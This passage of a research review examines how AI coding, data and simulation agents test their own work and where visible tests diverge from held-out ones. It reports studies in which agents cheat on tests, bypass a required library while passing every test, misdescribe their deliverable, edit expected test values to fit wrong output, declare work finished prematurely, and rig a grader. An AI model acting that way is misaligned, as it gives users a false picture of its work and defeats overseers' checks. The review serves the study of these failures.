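Claude's C Compiler was developed in a separate Anthropic project, not on SpecBench, so it can't have gamed SpecBench's visible tests. Its agents worked towards a different collection of more than 900 test programs. It compiled over 97% of the valid programs that combine features, and nearly all of its failures involved invalid programs. For instance, it accepted a function call with too many arguments. Of the compiler task's 299 held-out tests, 61 check that the compiler rejects invalid programs, which is a different requirement from combining features. This gap is better described as a blind spot in the tests that guided the project, though Zhao and colleagues call it reward hacking.

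More capable models generally cheated more in ImpossibleBench, but they had smaller gaps in SpecBench. This also suggests that most of the gaps in SpecBench came from programs that were too hard for the weaker models, rather than from cheating.

It is harder to interpret why the gap grows during longer searches. A model doesn't become less capable during a search, so the growth suggests that repeatedly selecting by visible score does some harm. An earlier Weco study, which the SpecBench paper reprints, found a similar pattern when agents tried to speed up code for graphics processors. The difference between their success on the visible measure and on the real one grew from 26.4 points after 10 steps to 57.8 after 100. But honest work would also produce some growth. An unfinished program fails both sets of tests, so its gap starts small and can widen as the easier tests begin to pass.

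### Do combined tests close the gap?

If an agent stops early because it sees no failing test, showing it tests that combine several features should help. Zhao and colleagues first added visible tests of this kind, then added others about as difficult as the held-out tests. They did not change the held-out tests.

The results were mixed. On the database task, the gap fell from 35 points to 9, so the agent could apparently make the features work together once a test required it. But that task has only 11 held-out tests, so the improvement amounts to about three of them. On the C compiler task the gap grew by 25 points, and on several others it barely changed. A change in the gap is also hard to interpret without the held-out scores, because the gap can shrink if the agent fails the harder visible tests.

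Broader tests had a clearer benefit for Claude's C Compiler. The compiler researcher Regehr ran it on programs randomly generated by two tools. After 11 bug fixes, about 200,000 programs from each tool exposed no further translation errors. This result is better than one might expect from a review for the software company Modular. In that review, the compiler engineer Chris Lattner found design choices that seemed aimed at passing tests and doubted that the compiler would generalise well beyond its test suite. But the generated programs are all valid C, so no number of them would reveal that the compiler accepts invalid programs. In Anthropic's account of the project, Nicholas Carlini, who ran it, writes that the verifier must be nearly perfect or Claude "will solve the wrong problem".

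Tests that accumulate over a project also help. In FeatureArc, agents extended one feature through several stages, and Wang and colleagues then ran held-out tests on the whole feature. Of the 273 runs that passed the tests for the last stage, 25.3% failed the tests for the whole feature. Among runs that had passed the tests for new behaviour at every stage, only 7.3% failed the corresponding tests on the finished code. This gap is much smaller than those in SpecBench, perhaps because each stage builds on the earlier ones, so its tests exercise old and new parts together.

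The agents in FeatureArc couldn't see any of those tests. *Built on Broken Assumptions (BOBA)* (2026) compared hidden and visible tests in a similar series of requests. When the tests from earlier requests were visible in the project, GPT-5.6 and Claude Fable 5 passed 4 to 5 percentage points more of the later tests. Some of that gain may have come from names and conventions that the visible tests revealed.

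An agent given the right tests can still fall short of a full solution. Ahmed, Ganhotra and colleagues (2025), in *Investigating Test Overfitting on SWE-bench*, gave Claude 3.7 Sonnet the benchmark's own fail-to-pass tests. The number of solved tasks rose from 229 to 243 out of 449. Of the 223 patches that passed the revealed tests, 13 broke something that had worked before.

### Building to the Test

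The held-out tests in SpecBench still check what a program does. A user may also care how the program is built, and an agent can pass every test of behaviour without delivering what the user ordered. *Building to the Test* (Ma, Kereopa-Yorke and Schultz, 2026) asked agents to rebuild Microsoft's data table, a web page component, in a different programming framework. The request specified a reusable library that other programmers could import into their own pages, and explicitly ruled out a one-piece demo. The original table served as the specification, so the agents could look up any behaviour they were unsure about.

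The researchers had 222 tests that operate the table in a browser, by clicking column headers or dragging their edges, for example. A library doesn't display anything by itself, so the tests run on a demo page that should get its behaviour from the library. GitHub's Copilot CLI attempted the task 18 times, nine with Claude Opus 4.7 and nine with GPT-5.5, under three sets of instructions:

- *No access*: the agent couldn't run the tests and had to check its work against the original in its own way.
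- *Access with a warning*: the agent could run the tests and see their names and results, but not their code. The instructions described them as "a development aid, not as the goal".
- *Access without the warning*: the instructions dropped this phrase and some other guidance. They told the agent to finish once the tests passed and it had covered what the task required.

Ma and colleagues also audited four parts of each table: row selection, sorting, column resizing and keyboard navigation. They looked for each part's code in the library and counted the demo's calls to it. The last column of the results table shows how many of the four parts worked only because of code in the demo. Each cell lists three runs.

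| Model and condition | Tests passed, out of 222 | Parts that bypassed the library, out of 4 |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.7, no access | 177, 165, 189 | 0, 0, 0 |
| Claude Opus 4.7, access with a warning | 222, 222, 222 | 0, 0, 0 |
| Claude Opus 4.7, access without the warning | 222, 222, 222 | 0, 1, 3 |
| GPT-5.5, no access | 148, 166, 173 | 0, 0, 0 |
| GPT-5.5, access with a warning | 221, 222, 161 | 3, 3, 0 |
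| GPT-5.5, access without the warning | 222, 221, 221 | 3, 4, 3 |

The GPT-5.5 run that scored 161 had access to the tests but never ran them. In all five runs where GPT-5.5 used the tests, most of the table's behaviour bypassed the library. Two of Claude's six runs with access to the tests also bypassed the library, one for a single part and the other for three. Neither run included the warning. One GPT-5.5 run delivered a single file of 1,758 lines and no library, although its closing message described reusable components.

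Of the 20 bypassed parts, eight had no working code in the library. The other twelve had complete library code that the demo never called, because the agent had written the same behaviour again inside the demo. To confirm that this library code was unused, the researchers replaced it with code that does nothing and reran the tests, much as in mutation testing. No test result changed in any of the twelve cases. When they did the same to three parts that did use the library, between 7 and 15 fewer tests passed for each part. In one GPT-5.5 run, all 29 resizing tests still passed after the replacement, while in a Claude run with the same overall score of 222, the number passing fell from 29 to 17.

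Access to the tests improved the table's behaviour. Agents without access passed between 67% and 85% of the tests, and every agent that used the tests passed at least 221 of 222. Agents with access also worked longer, with Claude's runs taking 65 to 221 minutes, compared with 17 to 27 without access. But no test checked whether the library was in use, and agents often failed to meet that requirement. The tests could easily have caught this if they had run on a page supplied by the user that could get its behaviour only by importing the library.

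The conditions are harder to compare than they appear in the table, because the agents without access delivered no demo that the tests could run on. The researchers wrote one for each run and connected it to the library themselves, so a zero in those rows partly reflects their own work. One of these libraries had no code for arrow-key navigation but still counted as having no bypassed parts. The study shows that an agent can pass all the tests while neglecting what it was asked for, but with only one task and two models, it does not show how common this is.

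*SWE-Gate* (2026) has a larger sample of requirements that ordinary tests miss. It gives agents a repair task along with written constraints of the kind a code reviewer might impose, and tests the repair and the constraints separately. Four models produced 644 patches that passed the functional tests, and 221 of those patches (34.3%) failed the constraint tests.

### What agents leave out of their own tests

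The visible tests in these experiments came from researchers or developers. An agent that writes its own tests also decides what to leave out, and it tends to test the situations it had in mind while writing the code. If it didn't think of grouping by a joined column when it wrote the database, it probably won't when it writes the tests.

In Ma and colleagues' runs without access to the researchers' tests, the agents wrote between 1 and 11 files of unit tests, which check small pieces of code directly. The tables they built still missed 33 to 74 of the 222 behaviours, mostly ones that appear only when someone uses the table in a browser. In one run, Claude considered a browser test but decided against it because "the unit tests cover the logic". The table from that run missed 33 behaviours, the fewest of the six runs. None of the agents with access to the researchers' tests wrote their own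 unit tests.

*SWE Atlas* (2026) found that agents mostly test what a function should do, and rarely what it should not do or should leave unchanged. In one task, a document-management program had a function for processing mail. GPT-5.4 tested it only on messages that the program had already seen, for which the correct result is to do nothing. The test still passed after the researchers replaced the function with one that only returns 0. A second test with a new message would have exposed the difference.

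An agent may also test only the example in the request. Ahmed and colleagues describe a Django issue in which a page displayed JSON data in the wrong format, with `{"foo": "bar"}` as the example. The model's test used that same value, and its revised patch passed. But the developers' held-out tests also included a value that can't be written as JSON. The patch displayed this value as if the field were empty, while the developers expected the value itself.

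Across the 449 tasks, Claude 3.7 Sonnet wrote 229 patches that passed its own generated test on the first try, and 21.8% of them failed the benchmark's tests. For GPT-4o, the share was 33.0%. The models could then revise failing patches or their tests. After revision, another 22 of Claude's patches passed the generated test, but 14 of these failed the benchmark's tests. We can't infer much about current agents from the exact rates, because both models are old and Ahmed and colleagues didn't separate tests that were too narrow from tests that were wrong.

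The problem may not arise when specifications are precise and programs are small. Sion and April's three small services had precise specifications, and all of the agent's programs passed both the visible and the hidden tests. The agent's own tests still had gaps, so someone who later changes the code could break an untested interaction and still see every test pass.

An agent can leave fewer gaps in its tests by testing each requirement in the specification. In FeatureArc, the held-out tests for new behaviour passed in 54.9% of stages where the agent's checks covered every acceptance criterion, compared with 42.1% where they covered only some. The difference was about the same (50.4% against 38.5%) when Wang and colleagues compared agents working on the same stage. But 45% of the stages with full coverage still failed, mostly after an earlier failure that the agent hadn't noticed. The current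 stage's criteria didn't prompt the agent to retest older code.

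## Which checks can data and scientific agents write when the right answer is unknown?

Every query to a database program has a right answer, which an agent can work out by hand for a few rows, but an agent that analyses data often has nothing to compare its result with. A bug report usually describes an input and a wrong output, whereas a manager who asks for last year's revenue by region can't include the expected figures because nobody knows them yet.

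A wrong analysis also tends to run without an error. *Trace Integrity for LLM Data Agents* (2026) gives examples of queries that group rows by the wrong key or omit a filter, and of an agent that reports excluding trial accounts when its query included them. In *Fail Loudly* (2026), Yan, Deng and colleagues examined 580 runs in which the data agent DS-STAR scored zero. In 405 of them (69.8%), the agent delivered a wrong result that looked normal.

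The agent can still check some things without knowing the answer, such as whether a step that shouldn't change a total has changed it.

### A join that inflates revenue

Suppose a sales table contains one order for each of four customers, and a separate customer table lists each customer's region. To calculate revenue by region, the agent joins the two tables. Two of the customers, Ann and Bob, each have two rows in the customer table, so their orders appear twice in the joined table.

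| Customer | Sales before the join | Rows in the customer table | Sales after the join |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ann | 90 | 2 | 180 |
| Bob | 60 | 2 | 120 |
| Cy | 150 | 1 | 150 |
| Di | 700 | 1 | 700 |
| Total | 1,000 | 6 | 1,150 |

The join raises no error, and 1,150 is a believable figure. The agent can catch the mistake with one assertion, because adding a region to each order shouldn't change the total:

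```python
joined = sales.merge(customers, on="customer")
assert joined["amount"].sum() == sales["amount"].sum()
```

Here the assertion compares 1,150 with 1,000 and fails. But it would pass if Cy were also missing from the customer table, because the join would then drop Cy's 150 and add 150 from duplicate rows, for a total of 1,000. A row count would catch this error, since the join would turn four rows into five.

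Neither check detects a column labelled with the wrong currency. If the amounts are in pounds and the report labels them as dollars, the total is 1,000 before and after the join. To find the mistake, the agent needs outside information, such as the documentation for the column or a figure from the accounts. The assertion also misses any mistake made before the first total. If the agent forgot to remove cancelled orders, both totals include them.

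An agent can also make the assertion pass with a bad repair. It could randomly delete one of Ann's two customer rows and one of Bob's, which would bring the total back to 1,000. But if Ann's two rows list different regions, her order may now be in the wrong region.

The table compares this kind of check with four others.

| Check | Example | Catches | Misses |
|---|---|---|---|
| Schema and range rules | Every amount is a positive number, and each customer has one row | Missing columns, impossible values, duplicate customers | Wrong values that look plausible |
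| Preserved counts and totals | The join keeps four orders and a total of 1,000 | Copied or lost rows | Wrong currency, or a filter missing from the start |
| A second method | Add up the sales table directly, without a join | A slip in one of the calculations | A misreading that both calculations share |
| Known special cases | A region with no orders has zero revenue | Stray constants, badly handled empty groups | Errors that disappear in the special case |
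| Relations between runs | Doubling every price doubles revenue | Fixed amounts added by mistake, prices written into the code | Errors that multiply everything by the same factor |

A second method is a better check the more it differs from the first. *A Tool-Invariant Framework for Teaching and Assessing Computational Methods* (2026) ranks asking the same model again as the weakest version, because both answers share the model's biases. *DPC* (2026), a method for choosing between database queries, has a tester agent invent a few rows of data on which two candidate queries must give different results. In the sales example, a query that copies orders and one that doesn't would give different results for a customer with two rows. The agent must still decide which query is right, but that is much easier with three rows than with three million.

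### Relations between runs

The last kind of check in the table is called metamorphic testing. According to *From Untestable to Testable* (2026), T.Y. Chen, S.C. Cheung and S.M. Yiu proposed it in 1998 for programs whose correct output is unknown. The tester changes the input in a known way and checks whether the two outputs are related as expected. For example, a program that squares numbers should return the same result for 3 and −3, and the tester can check that without knowing the correct result.

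For revenue R calculated from a list of prices p, the doubling rule is

R(2p) = 2R(p).

If a program mistakenly adds a fee of 50 to the total, its answer goes from 1,050 to 2,050 instead of 2,100, and the check fails. But a program that multiplies the correct revenue by any constant k, for example by using the wrong currency, passes because kR(2p) = 2kR(p). The faulty join also passes, because its answer doubles from 1,150 to 2,300.

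A different relation detects the faulty join. Swapping Ann's amount with Di's should leave total revenue unchanged, but the faulty join counts Ann's new amount of 700 twice, so the total rises from 1,150 to 1,760. This check also misses the currency error, because that error affects every order equally.

A relation is also a claim about what the requester wants, and it can be wrong. For example, a check that revenue doubles when every price doubles would reject a correct program if the shop gives a discount on orders over 500.

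*Falsification-Based Verification of LLM-Generated Optimization Models* (Li and Hai, 2026) uses mathematical relations to test optimization models. An optimization model describes a decision, such as how many vans to send where, so that a solver can find the cheapest or most profitable plan. A model that an LLM writes from a text may run and still describe the wrong problem. Li and Hai derived tests from the role of each number in the text. For instance, raising a capacity can never make the best plan worse, and meeting zero demand should cost nothing.

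The tests flagged none of the correct models and detected 56.1% of the main types of error. An earlier method, which flags a model if its result barely changes when an input changes drastically, raised false alarms on 54.9% of the same correct models. Avoiding false alarms entirely depends on knowing each number's role. When a language model extracted the roles, only 23.2% of the flags on models with the right final value pointed to a real defect.

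Li and Hai also proved that no such test can detect when the whole objective has been multiplied by a positive constant. This error is harmless if the user only wants the best plan, which stays the same, but it makes the revenue figure wrong. They also proved that tests that vary a single number can't detect a consistent unit error in one number. Swapping two interchangeable items can expose that error, as swapping Ann's and Di's amounts exposed the join.

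One useful check for data pipelines, which process new records as they arrive, is that the final table should be the same whether the records arrive once and in order, or late, twice or out of order. In *ArrivalBench*, Kothari (2026) had 11 models write pipelines for 40 tasks. The models could test their work on one fixed set of data, and between 86% and 100% of each model's pipelines passed that test. Kothari then changed how the same records arrived and compared each final table with one calculated from the complete set of records. Among the pipelines that had passed, the share that silently produced a wrong table ranged from 7.0% for GPT-5.6 Sol to 79.2% for Codestral. It was 16.7% for Claude Opus 5 and 48.2% for Claude Sonnet 5.

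Nobody had told the models that records might arrive twice, and real requests rarely mention it either. Warning one model about the hazards cut its silent failures from 48.2% to 10.5%, but its crashes rose from 9.0% to 37.0%. A crash is still better than a wrong revenue figure that nobody notices for months. Kothari, not the agents, wrote these checks, but an agent could easily run its pipeline twice on the same data and compare the results.

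### Data agents and their checks

There is little direct evidence about data agents that write their own checks. The two most informative studies each cover only part of the question. One has language models write rules for incoming data, and the other runs fixed checks on an agent's analysis while the agent works.

*PrismaDV* (Chen, Phani and Schelter, 2026) studied data-quality rules, such as "at least 99% of rows have an email address". Existing tools, including Amazon's Deequ, suggest rules from a sample of the data. PrismaDV also has a language model read the program that will use the data. In the paper's example, a program emails customers whose bookings are complete, so every completed booking needs an email address. Deequ missed this rule and rejected a batch of data over an unusual location code that the program could handle.

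The researchers tested the rules on 60 programs and five datasets. Each dataset had 25 deliberately corrupted batches, which would break some programs but not others. This gave 1,500 decisions, 827 about batches that were safe for the program and 673 about harmful ones.

| Source of the rules | Safe batches rejected, out of 827 | Harmful batches accepted, out of 673 |
|---|---|---|
| Deequ | 693 | 113 |
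| SWE-agent with GPT-5 | 648 | 51 |
| PrismaDV with Gemini 2.5 Pro | 230 | 195 |
| PrismaDV with GPT-5 | 112 | 305 |

SWE-agent, a general coding agent, caught most of the harmful batches but also rejected 78% of the safe ones. It wrote about 24 working rules per program, and a batch had to satisfy all of them. In a smaller experiment, such agents often found the right rule and then added others that didn't hold. PrismaDV with GPT-5 made far fewer mistakes in total but let 45% of the harmful batches through.

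PrismaDV's reported lead of more than 26 points is in F1, a score that combines false alarms and misses. The published figures match F1 for recognizing safe batches. Recalculating F1 from the table for harmful batches gives about 64% for both SWE-agent and PrismaDV with GPT-5. PrismaDV is therefore a better choice where false alarms matter most, but not clearly where missed errors do. A language model wrote the benchmark's programs and the assumptions that determine which batches are harmful, although people reviewed the programs.

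Yan and colleagues built RADAR, a harness that checks a data agent's operations against what the agent has already observed. For example, if a complete list of a column's values contains only "USA" and "Canada", RADAR rejects a filter for "United States" and returns the list. In another task, DS-STAR had to place two top-five rankings side by side. It joined them without specifying which rows belonged together and produced a table of 25 rows. RADAR rejected the same kind of join before it ran, and the agent then matched the entries by rank.

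Across 1,054 tasks, with both systems using DeepSeek-V4-Flash, DS-STAR made 405 silent errors and RADAR made 289. With its checks, feedback and automatic repairs switched off, RADAR made 377, so these features account for most of the improvement. Errors in transforming data fell from 12.4% of delivered results to 3.7%, but errors in choosing data fell only from 17.6% to 15.6%. This fits the sales example, where a check on the join can't establish whether the agent should have included cancelled orders. RADAR's designers wrote the checks in advance, so the result doesn't show how well an agent would choose its own.

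*Autonomous Data Processing using Meta-Agents* (Khurana, 2026) describes a system closer to test-first work. Before one agent writes the code for a step, another writes a contract listing the expected columns, the allowed values, and whether the number of rows should rise, fall or stay the same. In one task, a faulty merge of space-weather data multiplied the rows by 260, and a fixed rule that warns when a table grows by 500% or more caught the error. That rule would have missed the sales join, where four rows became six, but a contract requiring the same number of rows would have caught it. Khurana didn't test the system without its contracts, so their effect is unknown.

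A small study, *A Multi-Layer Testing Framework for Automated Data Quality Assurance* (2026), evaluated 25 data tests that GPT-4.1-mini wrote for football statistics. Nine added useful coverage, four were duplicates and 12 added nothing. None of these studies compares the same data agent with and without checks it wrote for its own analysis.

### The finite-element study

Scientific programs offer more relations to check than most business data. Energy or mass may have to stay constant, and a simulation's answer should converge as its grid becomes finer. Yang (2026), in *A Judge Agent Closes the Reliability Gap in AI-Generated Scientific Simulation*, reports that automated mathematical checks like these reduced silent failures from 42% to 1.5% on 134 problems. But they mainly establish that a program solves its equations accurately, and those equations may be the wrong ones. *Agentic Scientific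 Simulation* (2026) notes that agents can already write conservation checks, but that an incomplete problem description can still lead to several physically valid simulations that answer different questions.

Agents also have to choose suitable checks. *Scientific Coding with Large Language Models* (Hamdi, Shor and Lejeune, 2026) provides the most detailed evidence on how they do this. Its 17 tasks involve finite element analysis, which calculates how an object bends, stretches or vibrates by dividing it into many small pieces. They include permanent deformation of metal, bending of thin plates, stretching of rubber-like materials and vibration of solid objects. Some tasks repeat a problem with fewer helper functions supplied. Each task gives the agent a detailed specification of one Python function, and a program passes only if it agrees with a reference solution on every preset input.

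Fifteen models first wrote the functions in a single answer, without running any code. The best, Claude Fable 5.1, succeeded in 87.1% of attempts. Six of the models then worked in two harnesses that let them run and revise their code. SimpleAgent only lets a model run Python and submit the result. OpenHands also lets it edit files, use a command line and browse the web. Every model attempted each task five times in each setting. The last two columns show the estimated chance that three attempts would all succeed.

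| Model | Single answer (%) | SimpleAgent (%) | OpenHands (%) | All three correct, SimpleAgent (%) | All three correct, OpenHands (%) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 5 | 78.8 | 85.9 | 84.7 | 77.1 | 78.8 |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 68.2 | 75.3 | 82.4 | 64.1 | 72.4 |
| Kimi K3 | 62.4 | 72.9 | 52.9 | 57.1 | 30.6 |
| GLM-5.2 | 57.6 | 60.0 | 57.6 | 41.2 | 42.9 |
| GPT-5.6 Luna | 54.1 | 57.6 | 56.5 | 38.2 | 37.6 |
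| DeepSeek V4 Flash | 32.9 | 65.9 | 44.7 | 53.5 | 27.1 |

Running code helped every model in SimpleAgent, though some only slightly. Token and time limits explain part of the difference between the harnesses, since they ended 83 of 510 OpenHands runs but only nine of 510 SimpleAgent runs. With SimpleAgent, Claude Opus 5 had a 96.5% chance of succeeding at least once in three attempts, but a scientist who doesn't know the answer can't easily tell which attempt succeeded.

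The agents submitted 926 programs, and 249 (27%) were wrong. The agents had checked all 249 in some way before submitting them. Hamdi and colleagues sorted the failures of these checks into six kinds, and one run could have several kinds.

| Failure of self-verification | Wrong submissions | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Tests covered too few situations | 182 (73.1%) | GPT-5.6 Sol tested a vibration program only on a perfect cube, and it failed on a distorted shape |
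| Tests checked only general properties | 175 (70.3%) | GLM-5.2 took the symmetry of a matrix, among other things, as proof that its method was correct |
| Test and code shared an error or unverified assumption | 71 (28.5%) | Kimi K3 misinterpreted a material parameter in both |
| Agent changed the test, or its reading of the result, to fit the code | 30 (12.0%) | Kimi K3 replaced a correct expected stress with a calculation that matched its wrong output |
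| Agent changed the code after testing it | 15 (6.0%) | GPT-5.6 Luna's untested edit led to a negative amount of accumulated permanent strain |
| Assertions were too permissive | 11 (4.4%) | GPT-5.6 Luna allowed an error larger than the expected movement, so an answer of zero would pass |

Kimi K3 misinterpreted a parameter when it wrote a function to calculate the stress in a metal that hardens as it deforms permanently. It used the same wrong interpretation to calculate the expected results for its tests. The tests passed, but the function failed four of the benchmark's five checks.

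The 30 cases in which agents changed a test or its interpretation add to the scarce evidence on whether agents weaken tests they wrote themselves. But these cases come only from wrong submissions, and they include agents that explained a failure away without editing the test. The two largest categories are also harder to interpret without data on successful runs, since agents may rely on narrow or general checks just as often when their code is right. Three language models assigned the categories, but all three agreed on only 104 of the 249 cases, and a fourth model decided the rest.

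Writing good tests was also a different skill from writing good code. In a separate experiment, the models wrote tests in a single answer, and a test counted only if it accepted the reference solution and rejected the faulty programs assigned to it. Claude Fable 5.1, the best at writing the functions, succeeded with 49.9% of its tests, compared with 82.6% for GPT-6 Astra.

The researchers then paired these two models, with one writing the code and the other testing it without seeing the source. In one run on a rubber-like material, Fable's first program matched a known exact solution for uniform deformation almost perfectly. Astra tried other loads and shapes, and seven of its 15 tests failed. After a correction, four still failed. Astra then moved the object's whole boundary by the same distance, which should move every interior point by that distance too. One point moved to the wrong place,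 which led Fable to find an incorrect derivative. The third version passed all 27 of Astra's tests and the benchmark.

When Astra wrote the code and Fable tested it, the estimated chance of three correct programs in three attempts was 88.8%, the highest in the study. With single answers, that chance was 68.8% for Astra and 79.4% for Fable. Hamdi and colleagues didn't run either model alone in a harness, so some of the gain may come from being able to run the code rather than from pairing the models.

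## Who should write the tests, and who may change them?

Having a second model test the code doesn't settle what should happen when the code fails because the test is wrong. Suppose the customer table test expects five rows, but the user wants Ann's two rows merged. An agent that may edit the test can correct the number, but it can also edit any failing test to make it pass. If nobody may edit the test, the agent can't weaken it, but a correct program will fail, so the agent can't finish the job properly.

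Both problems have appeared in experiments. TDFlow kept trying to pass incorrect tests that nobody could change, and TDD-Agent, which could revise its tests, occasionally discarded a valid one.

### Five ways to divide the permissions

Developers can let one party write a test and another change it, and they can also control who sees it. The table describes five arrangements, several of which can be combined.

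| Arrangement | Who writes the tests | Who can read them during the work | Who can change them | Main cost | What can still go wrong |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Approve, then lock | The agent | Everyone | Only the person who approved them | That person's time before the work starts | The person approves a wrong test, or the agent special-cases its inputs |
| Separate testing agent | A second agent | The second agent, and sometimes the first | The second agent | More model calls | Both agents misread the request in the same way |
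| Hidden until the end | A person or a second agent | Only the author | Only the author | The agent can't use failures to find its mistakes | Correct work fails over a detail the request left out |
| Change with a reason and a review | The agent | Everyone | The agent, if a reviewer agrees | A review of every change | The reviewer accepts a plausible excuse |
| Stop and report | Anyone | Everyone | Whoever answers the report | Delays and unfinished tasks | The agent stops too early, or never notices the conflict |

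The TiCoder study found that people judge a proposed example more reliably than they supply one. So whoever approves the customer test should see the six addresses and the expected result, not only a sentence about duplicates.

Whatever protects the tests from changes must also be outside the agent's control. An instruction to leave the tests alone is not enough, because many models in ImpossibleBench ignored one. Read-only files are better, but an agent that controls the machine running the tests can still interfere with the results.

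*Built on Broken Assumptions (BOBA)* reports that its researchers found this problem while building a benchmark of long coding projects. They let GPT-5.6 repair faulty software environments by editing only the file that builds each one. They accepted a repair if the developers' own patches then passed the hidden tests. An audit later found repaired environments that rigged this check. Some contained code that reported a passing test as a failure, so that it would look like a true fail-to-pass test. The researchers dropped all 32 suspect environments and moved the grader to a separate container, which receives only the project's version history from the agent's side.

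Hiding the tests prevents the agent from shaping its code around them, but it also withholds useful feedback. A compromise is to keep the tests hidden and return one failing case, such as the input with Ann's two addresses and the five rows the program produced. The agent can use that case to fix the fault, but it could also special-case that input, so the hidden tests need other inputs too.

Human projects already have rules for changing tests. OpenStack's *Tempest Test Removal Procedure* applies to a shared test suite for cloud software. People may remove a test only if they link to its new location and no outside user depends on the old one. A reviewer can check these conditions without guessing at anyone's motives.

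*Agent Harness Engineering*, by Osmani, recommends automating part of the review for coding agents. A script searches each proposed change for markers that skip a test, and a reviewing agent blocks any change that comments out a test. Neither check would catch the edit that made the monthly export test expect cancelled orders, because that edit only replaced `[1]` with `[1, 2]`. To catch it, the reviewer needs the manager's request and a reason for the edit that refers to that request.

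Agents most need to be allowed to stop when they cannot change the tests. In ImpossibleBench, giving agents a way to ask for human help greatly reduced cheating by OpenAI's models. But an agent that reports a conflict between the tests and the specification should include evidence, because agents often dismiss test failures without checking them, as they did in FeatureArc.

### Anthropic's feature list

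Anthropic has published two harness designs that divide these permissions differently. *Effective harnesses for long-running agents*, from November 2025, deals with projects too long for one session, where each new session begins with no memory of the last. Without more structure, Claude often tried to build a whole application at once and ran out of context halfway through. Later in a project, Claude would start a new session, see that some features existed, and declare the job done.

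In Anthropic's design, the first session expands the user's request into a list of features. For a copy of the claude.ai website, the list had over 200 entries, all initially marked as failing. An entry for the shop's export might look like this:

```json
{
  "description": "The export leaves out cancelled orders",
  "steps": [
    "Add one paid order and one cancelled order",
    "Run the monthly export",
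    "Check that the file lists only the paid order"
  ],
  "passes": false
}
```

Each later session picks one failing feature, builds it, tries it out and changes the `false` in its entry to `true`. According to Seven Mental's notes on the design, that value is the only part of an entry the working agent may change. But this restriction is only an instruction to the model. ZenML's *Long-Running Agent Harness for Multi-Context Software Development* (2025) quotes the prompt as saying that "it is unacceptable to remove or edit tests". Anthropic stored the list as JSON because Claude was less likely to overwrite JSON than ordinary text. In their talk *How to Build Agents That Run for Hours (Without Losing the Plot)*, Anthropic employees Prabaker and Wilson (2026) acknowledge that the format doesn't prevent such edits.

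The entry is also still prose, so the agent that wrote the code, rather than a program, decides whether the steps succeeded. Claude sometimes marked a feature as complete after running unit tests or sending a request to the server, even though the feature didn't work for someone using the website. Anthropic then told it to test features in a browser, as a person would. This helped, but Claude couldn't see the browser's own pop-up alerts through the browser tool, and features that used them had more bugs. ZenML notes that Anthropic published no completion rates, bug counts or comparison with a simpler harness.

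Prabaker and Wilson report a problem with fixing the list at the start. The first session could fill it with hundreds of features based on a mistaken design decision, and later sessions then had to carry out that decision.

### Agreeing on what counts as done

In its March 2026 design, Anthropic postponed the detailed criteria and gave the verdict to a different agent. The harness has three agents, all running on Claude. It originally divided the work into sprints, each covering one feature:

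1. A planner expands a request of one to four sentences into a product specification. It leaves out most technical detail, because a mistake there would spread to everything built later.
2. Before each sprint, a generator proposes what it will build and how to verify the result.
3. An evaluator reviews the proposal, and the two exchange files until they agree. Prabaker and Wilson say that the evaluator objects to excessive scope, weak tests and missing edge cases.
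4. The generator writes the code and hands it over.
5. The evaluator operates the running application in a browser and grades it. If any grade falls below a fixed threshold, the sprint fails and the generator receives a detailed report.

Anthropic calls the agreement in step 3 a sprint contract. Two copies of Claude set the criteria before any code for that sprint exists, but after earlier sprints have shown what the application looks like. The user doesn't approve the contract, so the two copies can still agree on the wrong criteria.

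The first trial asked Claude Opus 4.5 for a program for making retro video games, once alone and once in the harness. The version it built alone looked plausible, but the game characters didn't respond to the keyboard. The harness produced a playable game, although one character overlapped a platform and a wall blocked the way through a level. The contract for just the level editor had 27 criteria. The evaluator's findings included a fault in how the server matched web addresses, which unit tests had missed, and a delete key that didn't work properly.

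Prabaker and Wilson say the harness run took about six hours and cost about $200, which Anthropic says was more than 20 times the cost of the solo run. With only one run of each kind, we can't tell how much of the improvement came from the contract, the evaluator, the planner or the extra computing.

The evaluator also needed a lot of human work. Early versions found real faults but then classified them as minor and approved the result. Over several rounds, the engineer who built the harness read the records for judgments they disagreed with and rewrote the evaluator's instructions. Anthropic found this easier than making the generator critical of its own work.

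After Claude Opus 4.6 was released, Anthropic removed the sprints and had the evaluator review the application after the build. One trial produced a music program in about four hours for $124. In its first review, the evaluator found that users couldn't drag clips along the timeline. In its second, it found that the record button switched on without recording anything. Anthropic concludes that an evaluator is worth its cost when the model can't do a task reliably alone. But an evaluator can't judge everything a user cares about. Claude could operate the music program but couldn't hear it, and the people who listened thought the music was poor.

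### What an undetected failure does to later work

BOBA measures what happens when a failure gets past the agent's own checks, which these trials don't. It uses 280 chains of 20 consecutive changes from the histories of 140 Python projects. A language model wrote a request for each change based on the developers' tests, which the agent couldn't see. The agent received the 20 requests one at a time, each in a new conversation, and always continued from its own earlier code. Nobody told it whether its earlier work had passed. Ten models attempted every chain eight times.

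On average, 51% of the attempts ended with every hidden test passing. The researchers contrast this with a 95% success rate on single requests, but a chain has 20 requests, and any of them can fail. If each request failed independently 5% of the time, all 20 would succeed in about 36% of attempts (0.95²⁰). The agents got through 39% of attempts without a failure at any point, so compounding explains most of the contrast.

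The evidence that failures spread comes from the requests that followed a failure. The table shows six of the ten models. Columns three to five give the success rate of the next request, by the number of earlier requests still failing. The last two columns give the share of newly failing tests that the agent repaired at the next opportunity, with and without a message that verification had failed.

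| Model | Chains completed (%) | Success, no earlier failures (%) | Success, one (%) | Success, three or more (%) | Repaired without message (%) | Repaired with message (%) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 5.5 | 66.7 | 96.5 | 93.6 | 78.1 | 30.1 | 60.0 |
| GPT-6 Astra | 53.2 | 93.9 | 89.4 | 69.1 | 12.0 | 39.3 |
| Claude Fable 5 | 51.5 | 93.3 | 88.2 | 81.0 | 19.0 | 37.9 |
| GLM-5.3-Flash | 51.1 | 93.2 | 88.9 | 77.7 | 16.2 | 48.8 |
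| Kimi K3 | 44.2 | 92.1 | 87.1 | 79.1 | 7.9 | 28.0 |
| Claude Opus 4.8 | 39.2 | 90.7 | 84.2 | 66.5 | 22.4 | 35.8 |

Averaged over all ten models, the next request fails 6.5% of the time after no earlier failures, 11.7% after one, and 26.4% after three or more. Some of this rise occurs because difficult requests come in clusters. To separate that effect from the effect of building on broken code, the researchers took the requests that followed a failure and also ran them on the developers' own code. These requests failed 9 to 19 percentage points less often on the developers' code than on the agent's broken code.

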